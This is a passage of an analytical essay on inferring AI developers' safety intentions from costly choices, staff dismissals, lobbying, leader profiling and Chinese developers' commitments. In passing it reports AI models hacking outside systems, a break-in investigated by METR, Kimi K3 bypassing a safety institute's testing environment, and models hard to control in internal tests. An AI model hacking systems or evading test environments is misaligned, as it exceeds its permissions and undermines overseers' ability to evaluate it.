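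Turning down a military contract is one of the more expensive ways a developer has shown restraint, but it concerns how customers use a finished model. The same company might still rush its tests for biological misuse.

The apparent lapse came in a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outside systems. Anthropic wrote that these were best understood as resulting from a misconfiguration rather than as evidence that the model had misaligned goals, but it later retreated from that account. Its engineers may have believed the account at the time, or Anthropic may have offered it out of self-interest, since a configuration error worries legislators less than a model with bad goals. OpenAI was more open on a similar occasion, when it brought in the evaluator METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in and METR published a detailed report. By Amodei's account, though, the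 incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, were less severe than OpenAI's.

The letter was one of nine things for which Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticized Anthropic in October 2026. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei concedes that the company could have handled the letter better and lists choices he considers more important, including strong filters against biological misuse, a delay to the company's Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei observes that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every one. Mowshowitz accepts that the choices were expensive but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, in ways that aren't obvious from outside. This is a problem for any attempt to infer a developer's intentions from its expensive choices, because an observer can't account for undisclosed reasons.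 The problem is less serious when the observer looks at many decisions instead of one, provided that the hidden reasons differ.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

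OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details. Korbak said the company told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to preserve people's ability to monitor AI systems. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests.

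The timing gives some support to the researchers. In late August METR had published its report on the break-in, and in September Altman had promised outside evaluators far more access. A company that regretted the scrutiny might want to discourage the staff who helped with it. But a careful company also dismisses people who pass secrets to outsiders, and staff who work with outsiders have the most chances to break confidentiality rules, even by accident. Both accounts fit the public facts, so the dismissals alone should change an estimate only a little.

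OpenAI's account would become more believable if it let an independent person review the investigation, or if it had previously fired people outside the safety teams for similar breaches. The researchers' account would become more believable if METR lost access, or if OpenAI gave the remaining safety staff less freedom to talk to evaluators.

Whichever account is right, the dismissals also affect what outsiders can infer from the behavior of OpenAI's other employees. The researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. Employees who worry about their jobs will complain less, so a public complaint is now stronger evidence of a problem, and silence is less reassuring.

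### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, leaders of four rival developers endorsed slower AI development within nine hours of one another. Amodei went first, with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outsiders confirm it, and he wrote that this did not mean halting training. His plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the first.

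That first step was to give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of ongoing access an employee has, including to the training process. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that evaluators would get offices, badges and company laptops. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, depended on other companies and governments in democratic countries. The third depended on agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

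The table draws on that report and on Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, for what the leaders said.

| Leader | Position in September | Conditions | What the company did by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow the pace of improvement and admit embedded evaluators | None for evaluators; coordination for the rest | Began work with evaluators, delayed training its next models, released new models, listed its shares |
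| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, promised to match the evaluators' access, put off a share listing beyond 2026 | Said OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety | Released two GPT-6 models, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, fired three safety researchers, released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Elon Musk, xAI (by then SpaceXAI) | Wrote "Dario is right" | None stated | Had promised nothing specific to check |
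| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct | The details needed working through | Had promised nothing specific to check |

The endorsements themselves are weak evidence. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. Congressional elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pressing for a forced pause. Once Amodei had spoken, a rival who stayed silent would also have looked bad, so the four statements aren't independent evidence. Musk's support is not very surprising, since he had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause. Any developer that is behind also gains from a slowdown that holds back the leaders.

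David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, proposed a harsher test. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, it would show they wanted regulation that favoured them or were trying to influence the election. The test is too crude, because a careful company may want a collective slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, for the reasons Anthropic gave when it dropped its pause commitment. When Amodei wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, he was discussing an agreement between countries to slow down together, not a company slowing down alone.

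It is fairer to judge each company by what it promised. Anthropic kept its one unconditional promise, at least as far as starting work with evaluators, and its six-week training delay went beyond that promise. OpenAI's cancellation fits Altman's remark that the company could act without waiting for a law. His promise on evaluators deserves the most attention, since the dismissed researchers were still urging OpenAI in October to keep its word on outside monitors. The models that both companies released in November can't be judged against the promise to slow down, because nobody had specified what pace would be too fast.

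OpenAI and Anthropic also made opposite decisions about selling shares to the public, and the reasons given for each involved safety. Altman said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Huxiu reports that some people familiar with Anthropic's plans thought a listing would suit its commitments, because public companies face stricter disclosure and more outside supervision. Both arguments are reasonable, so a company's stated reason is very weak evidence of its intentions without evidence about its finances.

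On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, tried to put numbers on the idea. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Developers would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The two men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The suggested yardstick was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For $N$ successive pieces of text, to which the model had given probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$, it is

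$$\text{perplexity} = \left(p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

A model that gives every correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better predictor scores lower.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that such a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. A company could presumably use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking while barely changing how well it predicts text.

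His objections look sound, but a company that wanted to avoid any limit could raise them too. Likewise, a company might propose a metric because it would constrain rivals more than itself. Anthropic gave up some secrecy by publishing the figures, so publishing them is better evidence of good faith than the offer to collaborate. Either company would provide further useful evidence by accepting a limit that its own next model might exceed.

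### Slower indicators

Decisions as visible as cancelling a launch come only a few times a year. In between, an observer can follow changes that build up over months.

| Indicator | At a careful developer | At a reckless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Departures | Safety staff leave at about the same rate as others, and successors keep their authority | Senior safety staff leave in clusters after disputes, and their posts stay empty |
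| Safety staffing | People and computing power grow with the company's models | Headcount grows on paper while the teams lack computing power |
| Publication | Unflattering results appear, and on time | Reports become later and thinner, and bad results come from outsiders |
| Lobbying | The company backs specific rules that would bind its own next model | It praises regulation in general and opposes each actual bill |
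| Outside testing | Testers get early access, enough time and freedom to publish | Testers get a few days, a restricted model or a contract that lets the company block findings |
| Employees' worries | Worries reach the people who decide, and plans change | Launches go ahead unchanged, and staff turn to the press |

Counts of departures are easy to misread. Huxiu reports that 44 people had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and only 9 the other way. If OpenAI had five times as many employees, though, about the same share of each company's staff would have switched. The figures also mix safety researchers with everyone else, and Anthropic's fast-rising valuation would have attracted people who never thought about safety. A resignation with a specific public reason deserves more attention than the total, especially if the person gives up money to speak. One such resignation, from Anthropic, came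 shortly before the September calls. Like the dismissals at OpenAI, it shows serious disagreement inside the company, but not who was right.

For *safety staffing*, computing power is a better measure than headcount because it is scarce and product teams want it too. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. People who spoke to Fortune in May 2024 said the team never received that much. OpenAI dissolved the team that month after the team's leaders resigned. Outsiders learned of the shortfall only when people left, as is usual with internal budgets. A fall in published safety research can be a rough warning sign, but a company may also publish less because the work has become commercially sensitive.

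*Lobbying* is useful evidence because bills have exact wording. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law on frontier AI when, by Amodei's account, regulation was unpopular and supporting it was politically risky. Yet in 2026 it gave Congress a draft bill that, according to Mowshowitz, would have overridden significant parts of state law. Calvin objected that the draft also made it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. The draft leaked, and in November Amodei wrote in an essay that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. An observer should give the draft more weight than the essay because Anthropic wrote the draft for a narrower audience, though a draft may also be an opening bid in a negotiation. Support for export controls is weaker evidence of care, because controls on AI chips mostly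 hurt an American developer's Chinese rivals.

The terms a developer sets for *outside testing* are harder to fake than a statement of support for it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for evaluations that had previously taken months. Embedded evaluators would be a large improvement if they were allowed to publish what they find, but they wouldn't automatically be independent. Mills describes concern about close ties and shared funders between evaluators and the industry. It is useful to check how a developer treats an evaluator that has embarrassed it, since a careful developer would invite that evaluator back on terms at least as good.

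Employees' worries have become a prominent indicator since 24 November 2026, when Axios published *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*. The article reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been hard to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

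Worry of this kind doesn't distinguish between the types very well. Careful developers hire people who worry, and a company with no worried employees may have hired none. The report is better evidence about danger than about character, since insiders at two competing companies described similar problems. Their employers' next actions should reveal more. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that it may slow down or hold back. Neither response commits the company to anything, so observers will have to compare later launch dates and rules for internal use with those that applied in November.

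## Profiling the people who decide

Anthropic and OpenAI both leave the final judgement on safety largely to a few executives, which is a reason to study those people. At-a-distance profiling means assessing a leader's traits or beliefs from speeches, interviews and biography, without meeting them. Political psychologists developed it to study foreign heads of government, because those leaders don't take personality tests for researchers.

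*The operational code approach to profiling political leaders* (Dyson and Parent, 2018) explains that the method assumes people's words are related to their thoughts, and their thoughts to their actions. Either link can fail. A publicist may have written the words, or an executive who sincerely wants to finish a test may lose the argument with investors. A trait score describes how someone talks compared with other leaders, and it can't be used to diagnose a personality disorder.

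### Scoring an interview

The political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed Leadership Trait Analysis, one of the most widely used methods. It scores seven traits: belief in one's ability to control events, need for power, self-confidence, conceptual complexity (seeing nuance), task orientation (caring more about getting things done than about relationships), distrust of others, and in-group bias.

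The analyst first collects at least 50 interview answers of 100 words or more, about 5,000 words in all, from different years and on different topics. Hermann prefers interviews to speeches because leaders have less time to prepare their answers and less help with the wording. For each trait, the analyst counts the occasions on which the leader could have shown it and calculates the percentage on which they did. Finally, the analyst compares the leader's average with a norm group, a set of other leaders scored in the same way.

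Suppose a journalist asks the head of an imaginary AI company whether a rival's launch will change its plans, and gets this answer:

> We built this model, and we will set the release date. I ordered approximately one more month of tests. There is a possibility that they show nothing. The regulators asked for a proposal, and the collaboration went well. Our rivals promise to be careful, but I doubt it. We have the best engineers anywhere, and we will certainly finish the plan.

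The table scores it with a simplified version of Hermann's rules. The last column gives her averages for 87 heads of state.

| Trait | Occasions in the answer | Occasions that count | Score | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in control | 6 actions by people or groups | 4 by the speaker's side ("built", "set", "ordered", "finish") | 67% | 44% |
| Need for power | Those 4 actions | 1 that directs other people ("ordered") | 25% | 50% |
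| Self-confidence | 2 uses of "I" | 1 that shows the speaker in charge ("I ordered") | 50% | 62% |
| Conceptual complexity | 3 words expressing nuance or certainty | 2 expressing nuance ("approximately", "possibility") | 67% | 44% |
| Task orientation | 3 words about tasks or relationships | 2 about tasks ("proposal", "plan") | 67% | 59% |
| Distrust | 2 references to outsiders | 1 that expresses doubt ("rivals") | 50% | 41% |
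| In-group bias | 4 uses of "we" | 1 that comes with praise ("the best engineers") | 25% | 42% |

Analysts often turn the scores into a leadership style. The free software *leadeR* (Mukaigawara and Kertzer, 2026) does this, and its rules give the speaker an "incremental" style. Under these rules, a leader counts as open to information if complexity is higher than self-confidence, as it is here. But if the speaker had left out "approximately", complexity would have dropped to 50%, level with self-confidence, and the style would have become "expansionistic". An answer of 61 words is far too short to support either label. *leadeR* can resample a text many times to estimate how much each score might vary by chance.

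None of Hermann's seven traits measures concern about harm to other people, and more text wouldn't fix that. An analyst who wants to know whether someone would skip a safety test has to infer it from traits that Hermann chose for a different purpose. The most reassuring thing in the answer is that the speaker ordered another month of tests, but the word "ordered" only raises the scores for control, power and self-confidence.

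### Operational codes and motives

An operational code is a set of beliefs about what politics is like and how best to act in it. Nathan Leites produced the first studies after the Second World War, when the US government wanted help understanding how Soviet leaders negotiated. Alexander George later reorganised the idea into ten questions, such as whether political life is essentially harmonious or full of conflict. The early profiles depended heavily on each analyst's interpretation, so a group led by Stephen Walker devised a way to answer the questions by counting verbs.

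Their Verbs in Context System takes sentences in which somebody does something to somebody else. The coder or software

1. records whether the actor is the speaker's own side ("self") or someone else ("other"),
2. scores the verb from −3 to +3, where −3 is a punishment, −2 a threat, −1 opposition, +1 support, +2 a promise and +3 a reward, and
3. notes the target and the topic.

When Vladimir Putin said "We are using force against the bandits, not the people", Dyson and Parent coded the statement as self, −3, and categorized it under terrorism and Chechnya.

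Three of the resulting indices matter most. *Strategy* is the share of the speaker's own actions that are cooperative minus the share that are hostile. *Image of others* is the same calculation for everyone else's actions. *Control* is the speaker's own actions as a share of all actions. Suppose an executive says the company supported a bill, promised testers access and sued a rival, and that the rival opposed the bill. Two of the company's three actions are cooperative and one is hostile, so strategy is 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Image of others is −1 because the only outside action is hostile. Control is 3/4 = 0.75 because the company took three of the four actions.

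Dyson and Parent applied the system to more than a million words that Putin spoke about foreign policy up to the end of 2016. His image of others scored 0.48, the average for eleven leaders of mainstream powers, while five leaders of "rogue" states averaged 0.15. Dyson and Parent concluded that his beliefs were broadly mainstream, apart from extreme aggressiveness towards terrorism and a preoccupation with control, and that he was an opportunist rather than a strategist.

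Russia had already annexed Crimea by then, and in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The profile was meant for policymakers to combine with other information, and "opportunist" may have been a useful warning, so the invasion doesn't refute it. But the invasion does show that a leader with an average score can start a major war. An AI executive who talks cooperatively about most things could likewise be ruthless about one rival, so it makes sense to score each topic separately.

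The system also includes an index called *risk orientation*, which, despite its name, measures how predictable a leader's tactics are, based on how unevenly the leader's actions are spread over the six kinds of verb. A leader who only makes promises gets the maximum score of 1, which counts as accepting risk under the scheme. Anyone with only one coded sentence gets the same score, because one sentence can only fall into one category.

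Small samples therefore inflate the index. Putin scored 0.34 and the mainstream leaders 0.19, but his figure is an average of 168 scores. Recalculating the index from the published average shares of each kind of verb gives about 0.25 for Putin and 0.20 for the others, so much of the gap may come from how the text was divided. Even a perfectly measured score would be very weak evidence of whether someone would release an undertested model.

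David Winter developed motive coding to infer what leaders want from their words. Coders mark images of achievement (doing something well or first), affiliation (friendship and closeness) and power (having an impact on others), and count them per 1,000 words. "We will build the best model in the world" is an achievement image, while "we will make regulators listen" is a power image. Winter found that American presidents whose inaugural addresses contained more power imagery were more likely to take the country into war. However, there have been only a few dozen presidents, and many had help with their speeches. Winter argues that leaders choose their speechwriters and approve the text, which is a reasonable defence for a major address but less so for a company blog post.

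### Whether the scores mean anything

Trained coders usually agree with each other. Across several studies, Hermann reported agreement scores from 0.78 to 1.00 for the seven traits, where 1 is perfect. Agreement shows only that the rules are clear, since two people can get the same count of the word "I" without learning anything about self-confidence.

She also compared her profiles of 21 leaders with ratings by journalists and former officials who had dealt with them, and found an average correlation of 0.84. That is impressive, although journalists form their impressions partly from the same interviews.

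Her 1980 study looked more directly at what leaders do, comparing six characteristics of 45 heads of government with their governments' foreign policy. Leaders who were nationalistic, distrustful, keen on power, confident of controlling events and low in conceptual complexity tended to lead governments that acted independently and aggressively. Leaders with the opposite profile tended to lead more cooperative governments. The strength of these links depended on the leaders' interest and training in foreign affairs.

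Causation could also run the other way. The leader of a country with hostile neighbours has good reason to sound distrustful and act aggressively, whatever their temperament. The same applies to a chief executive whose company is losing customers to a careless rival. Trait scores can't remove the effect of race position, because race position affects what people talk about.

### Public words and private ones

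Profilers usually have only public speech, which leaders use to persuade. A few leaders left private records that allow a comparison, and President Kennedy is the best-known case because he taped White House meetings during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. *The Operational Code of John F. Kennedy During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Marfleet, 2000) applied the Verbs in Context System to his public and private speech and found that he was belligerent in private early in the crisis. Profilers cite Jonathan Renshon's more encouraging 2009 comparison of Kennedy's public and private beliefs as evidence that public statements can reveal what a leader privately thinks.

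Both findings can be true if public speech is a fair guide to a leader's general outlook but a worse one in the first days of a crisis. Public speech would then be less useful for predicting how an AI developer will react to a rival's surprise launch.

Saddam Hussein also recorded his private meetings and telephone calls, and American forces found the tapes after invading Iraq in 2003. One study used automated coding of 330,000 public and 58,000 private words to compare four measures of his outlook, both overall and when he spoke about the United States, Iran and Israel. In 13 of the 16 comparisons, his public and private scores fell on the same side of the average for world leaders. Scores from two leaders picked at random would match in this way about half the time, so 13 is good but not overwhelming evidence of consistency, especially as the comparisons overlap. He was hostile in both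 settings. The main difference was that he sounded more certain in public and weighed more possibilities in private.

A dictator who openly threatens his enemies has less to hide than an executive who wants to seem responsible. Saddam's tapes show that public aggression can be sincere, but they don't establish that public caution is. An observer could test whether an AI executive's caution is sincere by scoring the executive's interviews alongside emails that emerge in a lawsuit, though lawyers choose the emails that help their case.

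### Measures made for company heads

Researchers in finance and management have mostly studied revealing behaviour rather than speech. The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate used stock options, which let an executive buy company shares at a fixed price. A chief executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious executive should cash in valuable options fairly early. Malmendier and Tate classified those who held such options until the last year before expiry as overconfident.

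In data on large American companies from 1980 to 1994, the odds of making an acquisition were 65% higher under an overconfident chief executive. If other chief executives had a 10% chance of making an acquisition in a given year, overconfident ones would have a chance of about 15.5%. Investors also liked their deals less, with the buyer's shares falling by an average of 0.9% around the announcement, compared with 0.12% for other chief executives.

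Malmendier and Tate found that executives who held their options did not generally profit from waiting, which suggests they were not acting on inside knowledge that the price would rise. The measure is therefore probably a decent indicator of excessive optimism about one's own company. This could matter for safety, because an executive who overrates the company's engineers may also underestimate the chance that skipping a test will let something dangerous through.

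Arijit Chatterjee and Donald Hambrick tried to measure narcissism in 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies. Their 2007 index combined the size of the executive's photograph in the annual report, the executive's prominence in press releases, use of "I" and "me" in interviews, and cash and non-cash pay relative to the second-highest-paid executive. Companies with high-scoring leaders changed strategy more, made more and larger acquisitions, and had more extreme results, but did not perform better or worse on average.

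One ingredient of that index, pronoun use, later failed a large test. In 2015 Angela Carey and colleagues compared narcissism questionnaires with pronoun use among 4,811 people and found a correlation of 0.02, which is practically zero. The other ingredients can be explained without narcissism. A founder may appear in every press release because customers recognise the name, and the board usually sets the founder's pay. The finding about acquisitions may still be right, but it is doubtful that the index measures narcissism.

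Matthew Cain and Stephen McKeon took a simpler approach in 2016 and looked for chief executives with a private pilot's licence, since flying small aircraft is dangerous. Companies led by pilots had more volatile share prices, even after allowing for pay schemes that reward risk, and Cain and McKeon traced the difference to debt and acquisitions. The pilots may not have caused the extra risk, since boards that want a bold strategy may hire bold people. This matters less to a forecaster than to a scientist, because a licence could still help to identify a risk-taking company.

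All three measures predict financial gambles, in which shareholders bear most of the loss. A pilot risks his or her own life, but somebody who releases a model that helps make a weapon mostly risks other people's. People's boldness also differs from one area of life to another, so none of these results should be applied directly to safety testing.

The option measure would be hard to apply anyway. A private company doesn't have to publish its executives' option holdings, and even at a listed company it takes years to see who holds options for too long. Founders also hold shares to keep control, which has little to do with optimism.

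### Language models as coders

Until recently, analysts had to choose between slow human coders and software that relied on fixed word lists. Language models can now read whole sentences in context. *From Lexicons to Large Language Models* compared the main methods on four data sets and found that language models identified psychological qualities in text, such as empathy, as well as or better than classifiers trained for the task. The language models were also more consistent and took far less technical skill to use.

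For leaders, the most relevant test is *Measuring Politicians’ Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis* (Birkenmaier and Lechner, 2025). The researchers looked for two traits, agency (assertiveness and the will to lead) and communion (empathy and compassion), in sentences from the speeches, interviews and social media posts of leading German politicians. Three people first coded 1,000 sentences, with agreement of 0.70 to 0.78 for the two traits. The best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.77 against human labels on F1, a measure that combines the share of real cues found with the share of findings that are correct.

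Newer models would probably score higher, but there is a limit to how well any model can match labels that people disagree on. The test was also easier than real use, because only a third to a half of its sentences contained no cue, whereas 94% of the original sample contained no strong cue. Suppose a model finds 80% of real cues and wrongly flags 5% of other sentences. In 1,000 ordinary sentences, it would correctly flag 48 of the 60 with real cues and wrongly flag 47 of the other 940, so about half of its flags would be wrong.

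Birkenmaier and Lechner say that they measure a public persona. Each sentence reflects both what a politician is like and how they want to appear, and the text alone can't separate the two. They found that politicians of the German left expressed more compassion than those of the right. That fits what is known about the parties, but the result would look the same if politicians were only saying what their voters like to hear.

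A further problem is that a language model asked to rate a well-known executive's appetite for risk may simply repeat the executive's reputation, because it has read news coverage of that executive. In *Predicting leadership perception with large-scale natural language data*, Bhatia, Olivola and colleagues (2021) used patterns in the same sort of news text to predict how effective the public thinks particular leaders are, and did so about as accurately as human participants. They stress that such perceptions can be wrong.

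The analyst can reduce this problem by removing the names of people, companies and products before scoring, then check for it by scoring the text again with the names restored. If the score jumps, it partly reflects reputation. Removing names isn't a complete solution, since a model may recognise a widely quoted interview without them.

### What carries over to the heads of AI companies

Commentators have already tried to judge AI executives from a distance, sometimes on little evidence. In IMD's *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn’t be made by “dark personalities”* (2023), a professor at the business school questioned Sam Altman's fitness to make such decisions, partly because a magazine had quoted him as saying he kept guns, gold and gas masks in case of disaster. Somebody who prepares for disasters could just as well be unusually cautious, so a single quotation like this can't support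 a conclusion about character either way. The article also included a self-assessment, presented as an illustration rather than a real instrument, but an outsider couldn't answer its statements about impulsiveness, drinking and mood for someone else.

A proper profile of an AI executive would begin with unscripted speech, such as a two-hour podcast. Executives' long essays are less useful because colleagues may edit them and a language model may help to draft them. Even on a podcast, an executive who has answered the same question about safety forty times will have a rehearsed answer, so the answers to follow-up questions and unexpected topics are probably the most informative.

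The comparison group matters as much as the text. Heads of state talk about wars and treaties, while company heads talk about products that "we" are building, which alone would raise their scores for control. Schafer and Lambert's *Psychological Characteristics of Leaders (PsyCL)* provides trait and operational code scores from more than 54 million words, but a large collection of the wrong kind of speech wouldn't help much. Scoring twenty heads of other technology companies, using the same software and similar interviews, would be better. Comparing an executive's interviews with ones from a year earlier is even simpler, and the executive's habits of speech and the quirks of the software then largely cancel out.

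An analyst also needs to know whether the person being profiled makes the decisions. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days, with a new board. Before that week, a profile of the directors might have seemed as important as one of the chief executive, and afterwards much less so. Investors, major customers and the head of safety may all influence a launch without giving an interview. A person's traits probably matter most where that person can decide quickly and the rules are vague, so a profile is more useful at a company whose founder controls the votes than at one where a committee must approve each release.

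Nobody in any norm group has had to decide whether to release a possibly dangerous AI model because a rival is about to release one. Even in the laboratory race, which imitated that decision, people's choices among gambles did not predict who would play unsafely. A general trait score therefore deserves little weight. Suppose 60% of reckless developers and 45% of careful ones have a chief executive who is profiled as bold. These rates are invented, but they are about as far apart as the evidence could justify. A bold profile would then raise the probability that a developer is reckless from 30% to only 36%. Regulators who have met the executive may be tempted to raise it further because of a personal impression.

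It is more useful to code beliefs that bear directly on the decision. An analyst can go through two years of interviews and record, with dates, what the executive has said about four things:

- how likely the company's next model is to cause serious harm,
- whether the first company to reach some milestone will stay ahead permanently,
- whether particular rivals are careful, and
- what would make the company delay a release.

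The first three correspond to perceived risk, the decisiveness of the race and the expected conduct of rivals, which are reasons to cut corners in the race models. An executive who believes that the race is winner-takes-all, that the main rival is reckless and that the next model is harmless has good reason to hurry, regardless of temperament. The executive may still be misrepresenting those beliefs. But specific statements are easier to check against the company's conduct than a score for self-confidence, and an observer can notice in time when one suddenly changes, such as when the executive goes from calling a rival "responsible" to calling it "reckless" in the month before a launch.

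## Judging developers in another country

Most of the companies and executives examined so far are American. They publish in English, their staff talk to reporters, and lawsuits sometimes expose their emails. Observers judging a developer in another country usually have less evidence and find it harder to interpret. The most important case is the United States and China, because people in each country point to the other as a reason not to slow down.

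### What a border changes

Translation can change the commitments a document seems to contain. The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security. In the official English version of *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, it is translated as "safety" in the title and as part of "cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Because the word has both meanings, the framework's list of "safety" risks includes foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips.

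Partial quotation is just as misleading. One sentence in the framework calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and preventing safety risks the starting point and ultimate aim. An analyst who quoted only half of it could make China appear to put either innovation or safety first.

State influence makes it harder to tell whose intentions a company's conduct reflects. If a Chinese developer delays a model, its managers may be cautious, or an official may have intervened.

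Staff at Chinese developers rarely resign in public or leak draft bills, so a lack of visible disagreement is weak evidence that none exists. But many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Foreigners can download and test these models, while Chinese observers can't do the same with Claude or GPT-6.

*Mirror-imaging* is the habit of assuming that others reason as the observer would in their place. An American analyst may expect any careful developer to publish a safety report, because careful American developers normally do. In China, a company offering a chatbot to the public must usually pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who don't publish the results. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, a Bloomberg column on Chinese AI, Thorbecke (2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September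 2026, of which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer.

When reports are that rare, a missing one is weak evidence about the developer. Suppose careful developers publish a report with 10% of their releases and reckless ones with 1%. A missing report then multiplies the odds that a developer is reckless by only 1.1 (99% divided by 90%), compared with 3 in the earlier example. A published report multiplies the odds that the developer is careful by 10. These rates are invented, and the factor of 10 will fall as reports become common.

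### What Chinese developers and authorities have made public

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, signed safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by attacking them, and be more open about the results. The promises were general and did not specify a level of danger at which a company would stop.

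Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed developer, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, published a more specific framework in July 2025. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. It covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The laboratory tested recent models against these lines and reported that none had crossed a red line, so the framework has not yet required it to suspend a model's development or deployment.

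DeepSeek published safety tests of its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model.

Chinese authorities have discussed loss of control for longer than many foreigners realise. The first edition of the framework, in September 2024, warned that future AI might replicate itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 edition made preventing loss of control a governing principle. Yet Thorbecke writes that the September 2026 edition "explicitly adds" this risk. An observer who dated the concern to 2026 might wrongly take it for a reaction to that month's American calls to slow down.

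The 2026 edition of China's AI Safety Governance Framework adds a warning that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and that people may fail to predict or control its speed and direction. It also acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards of open models and that developers can't update every copy. This admission is notable because Chinese developers rely heavily on open models. Companies helped draft the framework, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), but it is guidance rather than law.

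Binding rules could have more effect. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) describes an opinion from China's Supreme People's Court under which the provider of a software model is liable for harm only if it was at fault. According to the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer owes. That gives developers a reason to test and keep records. Older regulation is weaker evidence. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese rules probably delay public-facing products but are unlikely to hold back frontier research.

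Companies' own conduct changed noticeably in the autumn of 2026. On 4 November Tencent (2026) launched its Hy4 model and promised a system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, within days. By 1 December it had published one of 81 pages. Thorbecke reports that Tencent was the first major Chinese AI company to include independent evaluations of frontier risks, and lists several other steps:

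- DeepSeek had outside assessors examine whether people could lose control of V4 Pro.
- Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of hacking.
- Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages.
- Alibaba added safeguards to its flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.

Tencent limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to reduce misuse, according to *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026).

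| Public evidence | What it would cost a developer or government that didn't mean it |
|---|---|
| The December 2024 commitments | Almost nothing, since nobody has announced a penalty for breaking them |
| The Shanghai red lines | Little, until one of the laboratory's own models crosses one |
| President Xi Jinping's July 2026 statement that AI should "always remain under human control" | Little abroad, though officials at home may treat it as an instruction |
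| Rules on AI agents (May 2026) and the court's opinion | Possibly a lot, if regulators and judges enforce them |
| Independent tests published with a model | Some money, and embarrassment if the results are bad |
| Weaker hacking abilities | A less capable product, perhaps including at ordinary programming |
| Withheld weights | Users and influence, partly offset by revenue from selling access |

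The reductions in hacking ability are the best candidates for a costly signal, and outsiders can check them. If Hy4 is much worse at hacking than other models that program equally well, Tencent probably did limit the training data. But the companies had other reasons to act. In August, Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, bypassed a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which was bad publicity. The Chinese government also has reason to worry about a freely available hacking tool that criminals could use in China.

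The government may have prompted several companies at once, so their actions may not be separate pieces of evidence. Suppose an observer starts with a 20% probability that leading Chinese developers would delay a launch over safety, and considers each company's action twice as likely if they would as if they would not. Five independent actions would raise the probability to 89%, but five actions caused by a single instruction from a regulator would raise it to only 33%. The instruction would still help predict what the companies do for as long as the regulator enforced it.

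### Three readings of China's aims

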